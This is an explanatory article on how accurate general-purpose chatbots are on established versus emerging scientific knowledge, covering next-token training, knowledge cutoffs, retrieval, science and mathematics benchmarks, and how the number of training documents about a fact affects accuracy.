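# How reliable general-purpose chatbots are on established and on emerging scientific knowledge

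## How a chatbot comes to know science, and how its accuracy is measured

A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a conversational product that runs on a language model. A language model is a program that produces text after training on a very large and mixed collection of writing. The leading chatbots answer university-level science questions very well, but they are less reliable when a topic is new, when few people have written about it, or when specialists still disagree.

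Established knowledge means findings that experts accept and that textbooks, reviews and many papers repeat. Emerging knowledge means recent findings that few texts have repeated so far and that later work may revise. How far and why accuracy drops between established and emerging knowledge depends partly on how a model acquires facts and partly on what researchers count as a right answer.

### Learning facts by predicting text

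Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text. They cut writing into tokens, which are words or parts of words, feed the model the start of a passage, and have it assign a probability to every token that might follow. Then they adjust the model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. In the notation of *PretrainRL* (2026), a paper on reducing factual errors, each token adds this penalty, and training minimises the average total:

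−log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the token that comes next in the text, and P is the probability the model gave it based on everything before it. Suppose a passage begins "Insulin comes from the" and continues "pancreas". If the model gave "pancreas" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1 (with natural logarithms). If it gave 0.01, the penalty is 4.6. The model learns to reproduce the sentence without anyone labeling it as a fact, because doing so lowers the penalty wherever the fact appears.

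A model learns particular facts late in this process. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a small model on biographies of invented people, each with a birthplace, a university, an employer and three other attributes. The model first learned general statistics, such as which cities occur and how often. Its predictions then stopped improving for a long stretch, during which they were no better than those of an ideal system with no information about any individual. The model began to link names with particular facts only after this plateau. The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data, which suggests that a model needs several texts about the same person before it can tie a fact to a name. The model could also make these links in sentences worded differently from the training text, so it had learned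 more than strings of words.

The experiment used invented people and a tiny model, but it makes hallucination, a common failure in which a model presents a false statement as fact, easier to understand. A model can learn what kind of answer a question about a birthplace or a protein function calls for without learning the answer itself. Zucchet and colleagues found that as soon as the model began to give correct answers about people in its training data, it also made overconfident predictions, the equivalent of hallucinations, about people who were not in its training data.

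This is worst for rare facts. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, explain that the expected adjustment from a fact is proportional to how often the fact occurs in the training text. A rare fact produces few adjustments, and later text about more common things can overwrite them. The model can often reduce its penalty more by predicting a generic continuation than by predicting the true but unusual one. Researchers call the many facts that each appear only a few times the long tail, which includes much of specialist science.

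### The training corpus and the knowledge cutoff

A chatbot's model learns from a body of text called the training corpus. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) gives the size of Claude Opus 5's corpus as more than 10 trillion tokens. The sources include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), pages from the company's own web crawler, licensed datasets, physical texts, some users' conversations, and text generated by other models.

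Such summaries, which European Union law requires, are too coarse to show what a model was trained on for a given topic. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), AIAL, a research group in Ireland, criticizes most providers for naming Common Crawl but not the dated version they used, so outsiders cannot tell which web documents were included. To count the texts on a subject, researchers have to use a model whose corpus is public, such as Olmo from the American research institute Ai2, or rely on a proxy such as citation counts.

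A corpus also has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which it contains little or no text. The text thins out gradually and unevenly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a documentation page from September 2026, gives a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable", and a separate date for the training data. For Claude Opus 5, the reliable date is May 2026, although Anthropic kept collecting some of the data until July. Anthropic's later list, which includes Claude Fable 5.2, gives June 2026 for all four current models.

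The cutoff date can also differ by subject. *Dated Data* (2024) introduced the effective cutoff, which researchers estimate separately for each source. In its example, a layperson asks for tax advice from a model whose advertised cutoff is 2023 but whose version of the tax code dates from 2022. One cause, Ai2 explains, is that even a recent web crawl picks up many outdated pages. Software that removes near-duplicates can also affect which version of a page stays in the training data.

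Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, looked for where models' knowledge actually ends by asking many models 1,713 questions about news events and finding the dates at which their scores fell. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model since replaced by newer ones, had a declared cutoff of January 2025. On a scale from 0 to 2, it averaged 1.25 for events up to February 2023, 0.93 for events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 for later events. Caution may explain part of the first drop, since the model declined to answer 47% of the questions from the middle period, against 29% of those from before it. Asking a chatbot for its cutoff is little help. For example, xAI's Grok 4 gave a date about a year too early.

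According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a model may also have seen material from after its declared cutoff, and only its release date sets a firm limit. Even that limit fails if the operator adds newer information to the hidden instructions that precede a conversation. A researcher who wants to test a model on findings it has not seen should therefore choose ones published after its release.

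### Stored knowledge and retrieval

Stored knowledge is what a model can answer from its trained parameters alone. Retrieval means finding documents, as web search does, and giving them to the model before it answers. This leaves the parameters unchanged, and the model predicts its answer from the question and the retrieved text together. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) describes an experimental design in which the model writes until it produces a special marker, the system looks up a value in a database and inserts it into the text, and the model continues writing.

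Retrieval can make up for a model's training cutoff, but only if the model searches and finds the right information. Pęzik and colleagues warn that a model may fail to detect that a question depends on the date, and that search results may be incomplete. They asked Llama 3.1, an older model from Meta, whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers called for action. Nothing in the question suggested that the answer had changed recently. The model used older, less protective American thresholds and didn't mention that they might be out of date. The European Union had set a limit at exactly that level in February 2024, about four months after the model's likely cutoff, and a search could have found it. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless it is reported with the model, the date and whether the model could search.

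### Age, coverage, agreement and difficulty

To call a finding "established" usually implies that it is old, that people have written a lot about it and that experts accept it. It is also tempting to assume that questions about it are easy. These properties often go together, but each can vary while the others stay put:

| Example | Age | Coverage | Expert agreement | Difficulty of the question |
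|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hard exam problem in mechanics | Old | Heavy | Full | High |
| The value of the Hubble constant | Old | Heavy | None on the value | Easy to ask, not yet possible to settle |
| The role of an obscure human gene | Often old | Thin | Little to dispute | Low for anyone who has read the paper |
| A result from last month | New | Thin | Not yet clear | Anything from low to high |

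The Hubble constant, which astronomers have measured since the 1920s, is the rate at which the universe is expanding now. *Distance-Ladder Measurements of the Hubble Constant* (2026) gives two values for it, in kilometres per second per megaparsec (about 3.26 million light-years). Observations of the early universe, interpreted with the standard cosmological model, give 67.36 ± 0.54, while a combination of measurements in the nearby universe gives 73.50 ± 0.81. The gap is more than six times the combined uncertainty. It has lasted a decade and withstood extensive scrutiny of data and methods, according to *The Local Distance Network* (2025), a consensus report from researchers in the field. A simple error looks unlikely because, as *CosmoVerse Data Challenge* (2026) points out, astronomers reach each value by several methods. The question was still open in October 2026. *TDCOSMO 2026* (2026),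 a measurement that uses galaxies as gravitational lenses, was not precise enough to settle it alone.

A chatbot that answers "67" or "73" without qualification misdescribes the state of the science, and training on more text about the subject seems unlikely to fix that by itself. A test that accepts only a single figure would also mark the better, qualified answer wrong.

Little has been written about many human genes. According to Eswaran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility*, most genes have tens to low hundreds of papers, while a few have more than ten thousand. Genes are neglected even when there is evidence about them. Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, examined 148 studies of gene activity that had flagged 18,295 genes in total, and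 only 161 of them appeared in the titles or abstracts. Some of the neglected genes are important. Rocha, Jayaram and colleagues (2023), in *Functional unknomics*, switched off genes of unknown function that flies share with humans, and found that flies could not survive without some of them.

Usually, though, older findings have more coverage. A finding first appears in one paper. Other papers then cite it, reviews discuss it, and textbooks include it some years later, each adding text a model can learn from. In most fields, a paper's yearly citations peak two to seven years after publication, according to *Attention decay in science* (2015), so a corpus that ends a year after publication includes only the early citations.

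The same lag appears across a whole corpus, since people keep writing about a year long after it ends. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, counted how often the word "In" precedes each year in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model with a cutoff at the end of 2023. The most common year was 2008 in the main stage of training and 2010 in a smaller second stage.

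This makes data on chatbot accuracy hard to interpret. If a model does worse on findings from 2025 than on findings from 2010, the cause may be that the 2025 findings are newer, that less has been written about them, or both. To separate these causes, a researcher needs unusual cases, either old topics with little text, such as the genes, or new topics with a lot of text, such as the coronavirus in 2020.

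### Ways of measuring accuracy

Researchers usually measure accuracy with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with agreed answers or grading rules. Many benchmarks are multiple choice because a computer can mark the answers easily and objectively. But picking an answer is easier than producing one, and can sometimes be done without seeing the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model to choose among the options with the question removed. On MMLU, a widely used set of four-option exam questions, it got 39% right, where random guessing gives 25%. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, it got 41%, where guessing gives 10%. A language model had written MMLU-Pro's extra wrong options, which seem to have been easy to spot.

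Free answers are closer to what people ask of a chatbot, but someone has to grade them. Expert grading is the natural standard, though it is slow and expensive, which keeps samples small. On a disputed question, the result may also depend on which experts do the grading. The cheaper alternative is a model judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. Without a reference answer, the judge has to work out the correct answer itself, and on an emerging topic it may have the same gaps in knowledge as the model being tested.

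A model marks answers much more accurately when it has a reference answer. Chandak and colleagues compared marking methods on mathematics problems for which software can check the answers exactly. They measured agreement with the software's results on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.72 when it judged answers unaided and 0.98 when it only had to compare them with the reference. Multiple-choice marking of the same material scored 0.26, mostly because it gave credit to a model that could not produce the answer on its own.

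No test format ensures that a score accurately reflects the ability it is meant to measure. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, lists errors in answer keys among the causes, along with the large effect that rewording a question or changing the names in it can have on scores. Another cause is contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data, which inflates scores. Contamination particularly complicates comparisons of old and new science, because exam questions on established topics have had years to spread across the web, while questions about last month's results have not. Part of any gap in scores between the two may therefore come from memorized test material.

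Accuracy alone also does not show whether a model that lacks the answer hallucinates or abstains, which means declining to answer or saying that it does not know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual grading rewards guessing over admitting uncertainty, because a guess sometimes earns a mark and an abstention never does.

On a multiple-choice test, simple arithmetic can remove the marks that blind guessing would earn:

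corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k) × chance, and solving for k gives the formula. Suppose that on a four-option test, where chance is 0.25, a model gets 85% right on established topics and 40% on emerging ones. The corrected scores are (0.85 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.80 and (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.20. The model's raw score on emerging topics is almost half its raw score on established ones, but after correction it is only a quarter as high.

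The formula assumes that a model that doesn't know the answer guesses at random among the options, but it can often do better by ruling some of them out. The small model scored 39% on MMLU without seeing any of the questions, and after the correction it still appears to know about 19% of the answers.

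## University exam questions compared with research problems

One of the most widely used tests of scientific knowledge is GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 four-option, graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It is part of the larger GPQA collection, which a team from New York University and Anthropic released in November 2023. Specialists wrote questions in their own fields. Two other specialists in the same field then tried to answer each one, as did three skilled people from other fields, who could use the web freely. The team called the questions "Google-proof" because a search should not be enough to answer them. According to *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a page by the model-testing company Vals AI, the Diamond subset keeps questions that the specialists got right and that at most one of the three outsiders got right.

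In a sample question, two quantum states last 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and the solver must pick which of four energy differences would let a physicist tell them apart. By the uncertainty principle, a state that lasts for a time τ has an energy spread of about ħ/τ, where ħ, the reduced Planck constant, is 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ electronvolt-seconds. The shorter-lived state therefore has a spread of about 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts, and only one of the options, 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, is larger than that. The physics dates from the 1920s and is covered in standard quantum mechanics textbooks. The solver has to recognize which principle applies and calculate correctly.

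Human scores depend on which questions are counted. According to labindex, a catalogue of benchmarks, specialists chose the expected answer to 65% of the questions in the larger collection, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes. People from outside the field scored 34%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Specialists scored 81.3% on the Diamond subset, but this figure is inflated, since the questions were selected largely because specialists had answered them correctly. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) uses a lower expert baseline of 70%.

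GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out, or about 19% after correcting for guessing. In Vals AI's runs, GPT-4o (May 2024) scored 50%, GPT-5 scored 86%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) scored 95%. The site LLM Reference lists 96.4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, from a run by the research group Epoch AI. Companies do not seem to have inflated their figures. Epoch AI compared the published scores of eight developers' models, the latest from 2025, with its own runs and found no significant differences.

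Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. One GPQA Diamond question is worth half a percentage point, and the standard error of Epoch AI's runs was two to three points, so a one-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better. Vals AI no longer runs GPQA Diamond on new models. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) declares benchmarks obsolete if they consist of text-only questions with easily graded answers that human experts can work out within several hours.

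Flawed questions also limit what the last few percentage points of a score can show. Labindex cites an estimate by Epoch AI that about 8% of the Diamond questions, or roughly 16, may be invalid. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score amounts to nine wrong answers. If 16 questions are invalid, the model must have matched the answer key on at least seven of them, when guessing would match about four. The estimate may be too high, or models may often be able to tell which answer the writer of a faulty question intended.

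MMLU-Pro, released in 2024, is broader, with about 12,000 questions in 14 subjects, including biology, chemistry and physics. Researchers have also compared its biology questions with new findings. Both tests mostly cover old, well-documented science on which experts agree. High scores on them show that a model can answer hard questions about established knowledge, but don't show how well it does on research.

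### From coursework to research

*Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (Chung, Gao and colleagues, 2025) includes both coursework and research problems. Its 57 problems in theoretical physics have five levels of difficulty. Problems at the first four levels could appear in homework or an exam, while a problem at the fifth could be one step in a published paper. The model must give its final answer as a short computer program. Software runs the program on many inputs and compares the results with those of the correct formula, which makes lucky guesses unlikely and removes the need for a judge.

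The table gives the share of problems that four models solved in February 2025, averaged over five attempts:

| Level | Problems | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy undergraduate | 8 | 75% | 85% | 97% | 95% |
| Undergraduate | 13 | 86% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Easy graduate | 11 | 25% | 76% | 87% | 76% |
| Graduate or easy research | 14 | 9% | 34% | 57% | 49% |
| Research | 11 | 0% | 18% | 15% | 7% |

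GPT-4o was less than a year old at the time. The other three are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their difference from GPT-4o is largest in the middle of the table. The bottom row covers only eleven problems, of which o1 and o3-mini each solved three at least once in five attempts. The models made mistakes in long stretches of algebra and in logic, and encouraging them to check their algebra with Python code barely improved the results.

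Chung and colleagues also had GPT-4o grade the full solutions from A to D against the expert's solution. It gave an A to 36 of o3-mini's 55 attempts at research problems (65%), although the software accepted only 15% of the final answers. Chandak and colleagues found that a model judge with a reference solution is very reliable when it only has to compare two short answers. The reference solution evidently helped much less here, where an older model had to follow a long derivation.

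OpenAI reported a similar drop in December 2025 on its FrontierScience benchmark, which has two sets of questions (Wang, Lin and colleagues, *FrontierScience*). Former medalists and coaches from the international science olympiads wrote 100 problems with short answers. Working scientists wrote 60 research tasks, each of which should take a researcher at least three to five hours. GPT-5 grades the answer to each research task on a ten-point rubric, and seven points count as success. GPT-5.2, the best model at the time, scored 77% on the olympiad problems and 25% on the research tasks. Its predecessor, GPT-5, also scored 25% on the research tasks.

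Research content explains only part of the 52-point gap. A short answer is marked right or wrong, while a research answer that earns six points out of ten counts as a failure. The question writers also tested drafts on OpenAI's internal models and discarded or changed the questions that the models answered well. This lowers the scores, especially those of OpenAI's own models, and nobody knows whether it lowers them equally on both sets.

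In mathematics, *RealMath* (Zhang, Petrui and colleagues, 2025) compared research papers with Mathematics Stack Exchange, a forum where learners ask questions. It used a language model to find theorems with one exact answer and turn them into questions. According to one such theorem, if n is even, exactly n²/4 + 1 of the permutations (orderings) of n objects meet three technical conditions ("shallow", "123-avoiding" and "centrosymmetric"). The tested model is asked how many there are and also receives the paper's text up to the theorem.

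OpenAI's o3 did best on the 633 questions from mathematics papers, answering 49% correctly, and it answered 71% of the 542 questions from the forum correctly. GPT-4o mini, a small model, got 12.5% and 41%. The research questions varied widely in difficulty. When Zhang, Petrui and colleagues sorted them by how well older models had done, o3 correctly answered 97.5% of the easy ones and 28% of the hard ones. Some of what mathematicians publish was therefore already easy for a 2025 model.

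### Research problems in 2026

All of these models have since had successors, and newer results on research problems vary much more. Wizwand's leaderboard *Scientific research reasoning on FrontierScience Research* has scores from May 2026. In physics, *PRL-BENCH* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) turned 100 papers from *Physical Review Letters*, published between August 2025 and March 2026, into long tasks.

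Two newer sources cover mathematics. In *LemmaBench* (Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat, 2026), models had to prove lemmas from papers about a week old. A lemma is a smaller result that mathematicians establish on the way to a theorem. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes MathArena, a platform with several tests based on new papers. These include ArXivMath, in which a model gives a final answer, and ArXivLean, in which it writes a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

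| Test | What the model has to produce | Top score | Model | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience research tasks | Long answers in physics, chemistry and biology | 33.4% | Seed-2.0-Pro | May 2026 |
| PRL-Bench | Derivations and calculations in physics | 44.3 points out of 100 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 |
| LemmaBench | Written proofs | 40.8% | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 |
| ArXivMath | Final answers in mathematics | 90.4% | GPT-6.1 Sol | October 2026 |
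| ArXivLean | Computer-checkable proofs | 47.2% | Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 |

Part of the spread comes from timing, since only the MathArena results include models from the second half of 2026. The tasks also differ in how much they leave to the model. An ArXivMath question contains every definition and assumption needed to solve it, while a PRL-Bench task gives a goal and requires the model to choose the theory and the method.

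In PRL-Bench, a wrong theory or formula accounted for 47% of GPT-5.4's errors and 51% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, while calculation slips made up roughly 20 to 30% for most models. Most of Claude Opus 4.6's failures were instead incomplete or unsupported answers. Zhang, Tan and colleagues interpret the wrong formulas as a sign that the models lack specialist knowledge. That is plausible, but the error counts do not show whether a model lacked the right formula or had learned it and failed to recognize that it applied. Most models did worst in astrophysics and statistical physics. The team suggests that training data covers those fields less well, but inferred this from the scores and did not measure it.

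The best score on LemmaBench rose from 12.3% on lemmas from August 2025 to 29.6% on lemmas from February 2026 and 40.8% on lemmas from late April. A better model cannot explain the first increase, because GPT-5 was the best model in both of those rounds. The February lemmas may have been easier, or the software that extracts them may have produced clearer statements.

The scores also depend on which model judges the proofs. GPT-5.5 accepted 41% of its own April proofs, while DeepSeek-R1 accepted 52% of them and Gemini 3.1 accepted 66%. In the first round, mathematicians checked a sample of the GPT-5 proofs that GPT-5 itself had accepted, and found 83% of the sample correct. Peyronnet and colleagues had no such check for the later rounds.

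The ArXivMath results are harder to dismiss. By June 2026 the test was nearly saturated, and LLM Reference lists 91.3% for Claude Opus 5 on that month's 49 problems. In August MathArena made the test harder by favoring papers that settle open questions. For 25 of the 57 August questions, an earlier paper had stated that the answer was unknown. GPT-6.1 Sol still got 96.5% in August, 91.5% in September and 90.4% in October, working with mathematical software but without internet access. Claude Opus 5.5 got between 80% and 86%. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with openly available parameters, got about 65% in the first two months and 46% in October. Only a year and a half earlier, o3 had answered about half the questions in RealMath, which used a less demanding selection of theorems.

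A model can reach a correct final answer without a proof, though. In the permutation example, a short program could list every permutation and count the ones that meet the conditions. For n = 2, 4 and 6 the counts are 2, 5 and 10, and a model could guess n²/4 + 1 from those three numbers without proving it. Proofs in Lean rule this out, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored only 36% on ArXivLean. Some of that drop probably reflects the difficulty of writing Lean code rather than of the mathematics. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that Claude Opus 5.5 may have come first because it is better at programming. They also found that GPT-6.1 Sol presented all of its wrong ArXivMath answers from August as guesses, so a user would have had some warning.

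At least in mathematics, chatbots can now answer some research questions that nobody had answered before. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in 2026, it also published two results on the gaps between prime numbers. Epoch AI has started to use open problems as test questions, choosing ones whose solutions software can check.

### Answers that a model can derive

A new theorem is an unusual kind of new knowledge because it follows from premises that people may have known for centuries. One sample lemma in LemmaBench, from a February 2026 paper, is short enough to work through.

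Let F be a function of positive numbers that has the same value at x and at 1/x, so that F(x) = F(1/x). Define two more functions, G(t) = F(eᵗ) and H(t) = G(t) + 1. The lemma states that G and H are even, which means that each has the same value at −t as at t. The proof for G takes one line:

G(−t) = F(e⁻ᵗ) = F(1/eᵗ) = F(eᵗ) = G(t)

The first and last equalities are the definition of G. The second is the school rule that e⁻ᵗ equals 1/eᵗ, and the third uses the given property of F with x = eᵗ. Since H is G plus one, H is even too.

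A model whose training ended in 2024 has everything it needs for this proof, even though the paper appeared in 2026. The definitions are in the question, and the rule about exponents is in many textbooks. Most research lemmas need longer proofs and less familiar background, but those proofs also build on what is already known.

Research problems are harder for a chatbot to answer when the premises are missing. In RealMath's smaller set of computer science theorems, o4-mini answered 42% of the questions correctly when it received the preceding text of the paper and 22% when it did not. Without that text, the model had to infer what the symbols meant.

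Theory alone cannot give a new measurement such as the value of 73.50 for the Hubble constant. The equations of the standard cosmological model work equally well if the constant is 60 or 80, and only observations can fix it. A chatbot could explain the theory without error, including each step by which astronomers get from the brightness of stars to a rate of expansion, and still have no way to calculate 73.50. It might answer "about 73" by recalling earlier measurements, but this would fail whenever a new measurement differed from them.

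Much of science mixes established and emerging knowledge. One research task in FrontierScience concerns phthalocyanines, a family of ring-shaped dye molecules. The task is to explain how chemists can modify certain nitrogen atoms in the ring of a nickel compound and how this affects the molecule's properties. OpenAI published part of the grading rubric and a sample answer, showing which points the answer earned.

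The sample answer got full marks for explaining why the traditional synthesis gives chemists little control, but most of that explanation was already in the question. It got half marks on the light absorption, magnetic resonance and electrochemistry of the new molecules, where it offered general principles. It discussed rings with 18, 20 or 22 shared electrons, whereas the rubric was about rings with 16 and 17.

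The chatbot got no point for the synthesis itself, which required explaining how the choice of metal ion affects the reaction. The building blocks tend either to form a chain of four or to close directly into a ring, depending on whether chemists use potassium or cesium ions or the smaller sodium ions. A good chemist might suspect that the size of the ion matters and could perhaps calculate part of the effect, but chemists normally learn which product dominates by running the reaction. A chatbot without access to that result can at best make an informed guess.

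Most of the research benchmarks leave out questions that depend on experiments. Zhang, Tan and colleagues chose theoretical and computational physics because they could check the answers without experiments, and they excluded mainly experimental papers. TPBench is entirely theoretical, and the other tests are mathematical. Excluding experimental questions is sensible when a computer has to verify the answers, but it means that the rapid progress of 2026 is mainly in fields where answers can be derived. A score of 90% on ArXivMath is no evidence that a chatbot can correctly report the result of a recent drug trial.

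### Difficulty or newness

If models do worse on research problems than on exams, this could be because research is harder or because it is newer. TPBench offers some evidence about which, because Chung and colleagues wrote most of the problems at its top three levels, from easy graduate to research, specially for the test, so models had seen few of them before. Even so, o3-mini's score fell from 87% on the easy graduate problems to 15% on the research problems, and the newness of the problems cannot account for that drop.

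Models and people may find problems difficult for different reasons. Chung and colleagues think that a good graduate student in theoretical physics could readily solve most of their research problems. They think research questions often differ from classroom questions in their novelty and links to earlier work, rather than in the difficulty of the reasoning. Models in early 2025 had the advantage of being trained on far more of that earlier work than any student had read, but they had many chances to make mistakes in a long calculation. The team suspected that o1 scored slightly higher than o3-mini on the research problems (18% against 15%) because it had more knowledge of the literature, but with only eleven problems, the difference is too small to support any explanation.

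RealMath comes closer to a direct test of newness. Zhang, Petrui and colleagues compared the accuracy of three older models, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on papers from 2022, before the models' knowledge cutoffs, and papers from 2025, after them. The models did better on the 2025 papers. If newness were the obstacle, they should have done worse on those papers, and memorized answers should have helped them with the earlier ones.

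Zhang, Petrui and colleagues doubt that mathematics became easier in three years. They suggest that the training data contained a lot of recent mathematics, so the models were more familiar with the topics mathematicians were working on in 2025. Nobody matched the two sets of questions for difficulty, so the result does not prove that newer material raises scores, but it makes it unlikely that newer material lowers them much when the answer follows from the text supplied. MathArena has likewise found that a model's scores on questions from before and after its release are almost always very similar.

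Giving a model more time to reason also helps tell the two causes apart, because extra reasoning can help with a hard problem but cannot supply a missing measurement. In Vals AI's runs of GPQA Diamond, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67% without extended reasoning and 75% with it. OpenAI also found that longer reasoning improved scores on FrontierScience. Models therefore missed at least some questions on both tests because they had not worked out the answer from what they already knew.

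PRL-Bench is harder to interpret. Models that chose the wrong formula may well have lacked knowledge, but all 100 papers were recent. Without comparable tasks from old papers, the benchmark can't show whether the methods the models lacked were new or merely specialized. Models could make the same error with a technique from 1985 that only a few dozen physicists use.

For answers that a model can derive, most of the gap between exams and research seems to come from difficulty and specialized background, and in mathematics the newest models have closed much of it. Reasoning alone cannot reliably supply observed results, such as what a drug trial found or which product a reaction gave, though anyone who has read the paper can easily report them. A model working from stored knowledge can give such a result only if it was in the training corpus, and usually only if it appeared there more than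 once.

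## How the number of training documents affects accuracy

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023) was among the first papers to measure how much repetition in the training corpus affects accuracy. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents relevant to each of a large set of trivia questions, then compared the counts with how often models answered correctly.

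### Counting the relevant documents

To find documents about a given fact, Kandpal and colleagues used entity linking, in which software finds the people, places and things that a text mentions and matches each to an entry in a reference database. Searching for one exact sentence would have missed every document that words the fact differently. They ran the software on five corpora totaling 2.1 terabytes, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores, and recorded which documents mentioned which entities.

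They then did the same with the questions and their answers. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the software identifies Dante in the question and Florence in the answer, and the count is the number of documents that mention both. If a question names several entities, the team used the one that appears most often alongside the answer. They dropped questions for which the software found no entity or no document.

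A document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. When the team read one counted document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some relevant information. So the counts are perhaps three times the number of documents that give the answer.

The models answered without looking anything up. The largest was BLOOM-176B, an open model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, a standard set of trivia questions, it got 25% right with about 10 relevant training documents and more than 55% right with about 10,000. On average, each tenfold increase in documents added about ten percentage points. Results were similar for the GPT-Neo family of models and for Natural Questions, another question set.

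Counting the documents that mention only the question's subject, or only the answer, predicts accuracy less well than counting those that mention both. Each simpler count rises with accuracy overall, but neither predicted accuracy among questions with fewer than five documents that mention both subject and answer. Plenty of text about Dante does not teach a model his birthplace unless some of it also mentions Florence. The same presumably applies in science, where only one of the thousands of papers on a protein may report a particular property.

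### Evidence that the documents cause the difference

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are simply harder by measuring human accuracy on Natural Questions. Five people had answered each question with access to the necessary Wikipedia text, and the team scored one person's answer against the other four. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. The team suggests this is because rare facts tend to make simple questions and have short Wikipedia pages. The result makes it unlikely that the questions about rare facts were confusing or badly worded, although people could read the answer while the models had to rely on memory.

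A retraining experiment gives stronger evidence that the number of relevant documents affects accuracy. The team trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a corpus of web pages. They grouped TriviaQA questions by how many relevant documents C4 contained, picked 100 from each group, deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a second model on what remained. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. On questions that had few, the two models differed little because the first had also done badly.

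The experiment was fairly crude because the deletions removed about 30% of the corpus. The second model therefore trained for fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general, and it also missed whatever else those documents contained. Still, the gap between the models was widest on the questions for which the most documents had been deleted, as one would expect if the first model had learned the answers from those documents.

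### Larger models, larger corpora and supplied documents

Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would need to be to answer questions about rare facts well. On questions from Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in parameters. Extending this trend, they calculated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters, almost six million times as many as BLOOM-176B, to match people or a strong specialized system. The paper's introduction gives 10¹⁵, and both figures lie far outside the range of the data. The BLOOM models were all trained on the same corpus, so the estimate doesn't account for any gain from better training text.

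The team expected more training text to improve accuracy only a little. Although different groups had collected the five corpora independently, a fact that was rare in one was usually rare in the others (rank correlations ranged from 0.87 to 0.97). A corpus five times as large would therefore contain roughly five times as many documents on each fact. At ten percentage points per tenfold increase, accuracy would rise by about seven points.

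Giving GPT-Neo models the 300-word Wikipedia passage that contained the answer worked much better. It raised accuracy greatly, especially for rare facts, and the models then did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents, as people had. Giving them three passages chosen by a simple keyword search also raised accuracy, however many relevant training documents a question had, although the search's success still depended slightly on that number.

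### How many exposures a fact needs

In real text, common facts differ from rare ones in many ways besides their frequency. To isolate the effect of frequency, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people and controlled how often each fact appeared. They call each appearance of a fact during training an exposure, whether the wording is new or repeated.

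They measured stored knowledge in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Each invented person's details, excluding the name, came to about 47.6 bits.

When each fact had 1,000 exposures, the models could store about two bits per parameter, almost regardless of their size and design. With 100 exposures, they could store about one. At two bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, or the details of almost 300 million such people. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined, so a large chatbot should have ample room for established science. These figures describe a model's total capacity, not the number of exposures that any single fact needs.

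The rest of the training text can greatly reduce this capacity. In one experiment, only an eighth of the text was about the people of interest, with 100 exposures to each person. The rest was about people drawn from a pool of 100 million, most of whom appeared once or not at all. The models' capacity for facts about the people of interest fell by a factor of 20. With 300 exposures each, it fell by a factor of three, and with 1,000, by a factor of 1.3. Capacity did not fall when the other seven-eighths of the text repeatedly described a pool of only 1,000 people.

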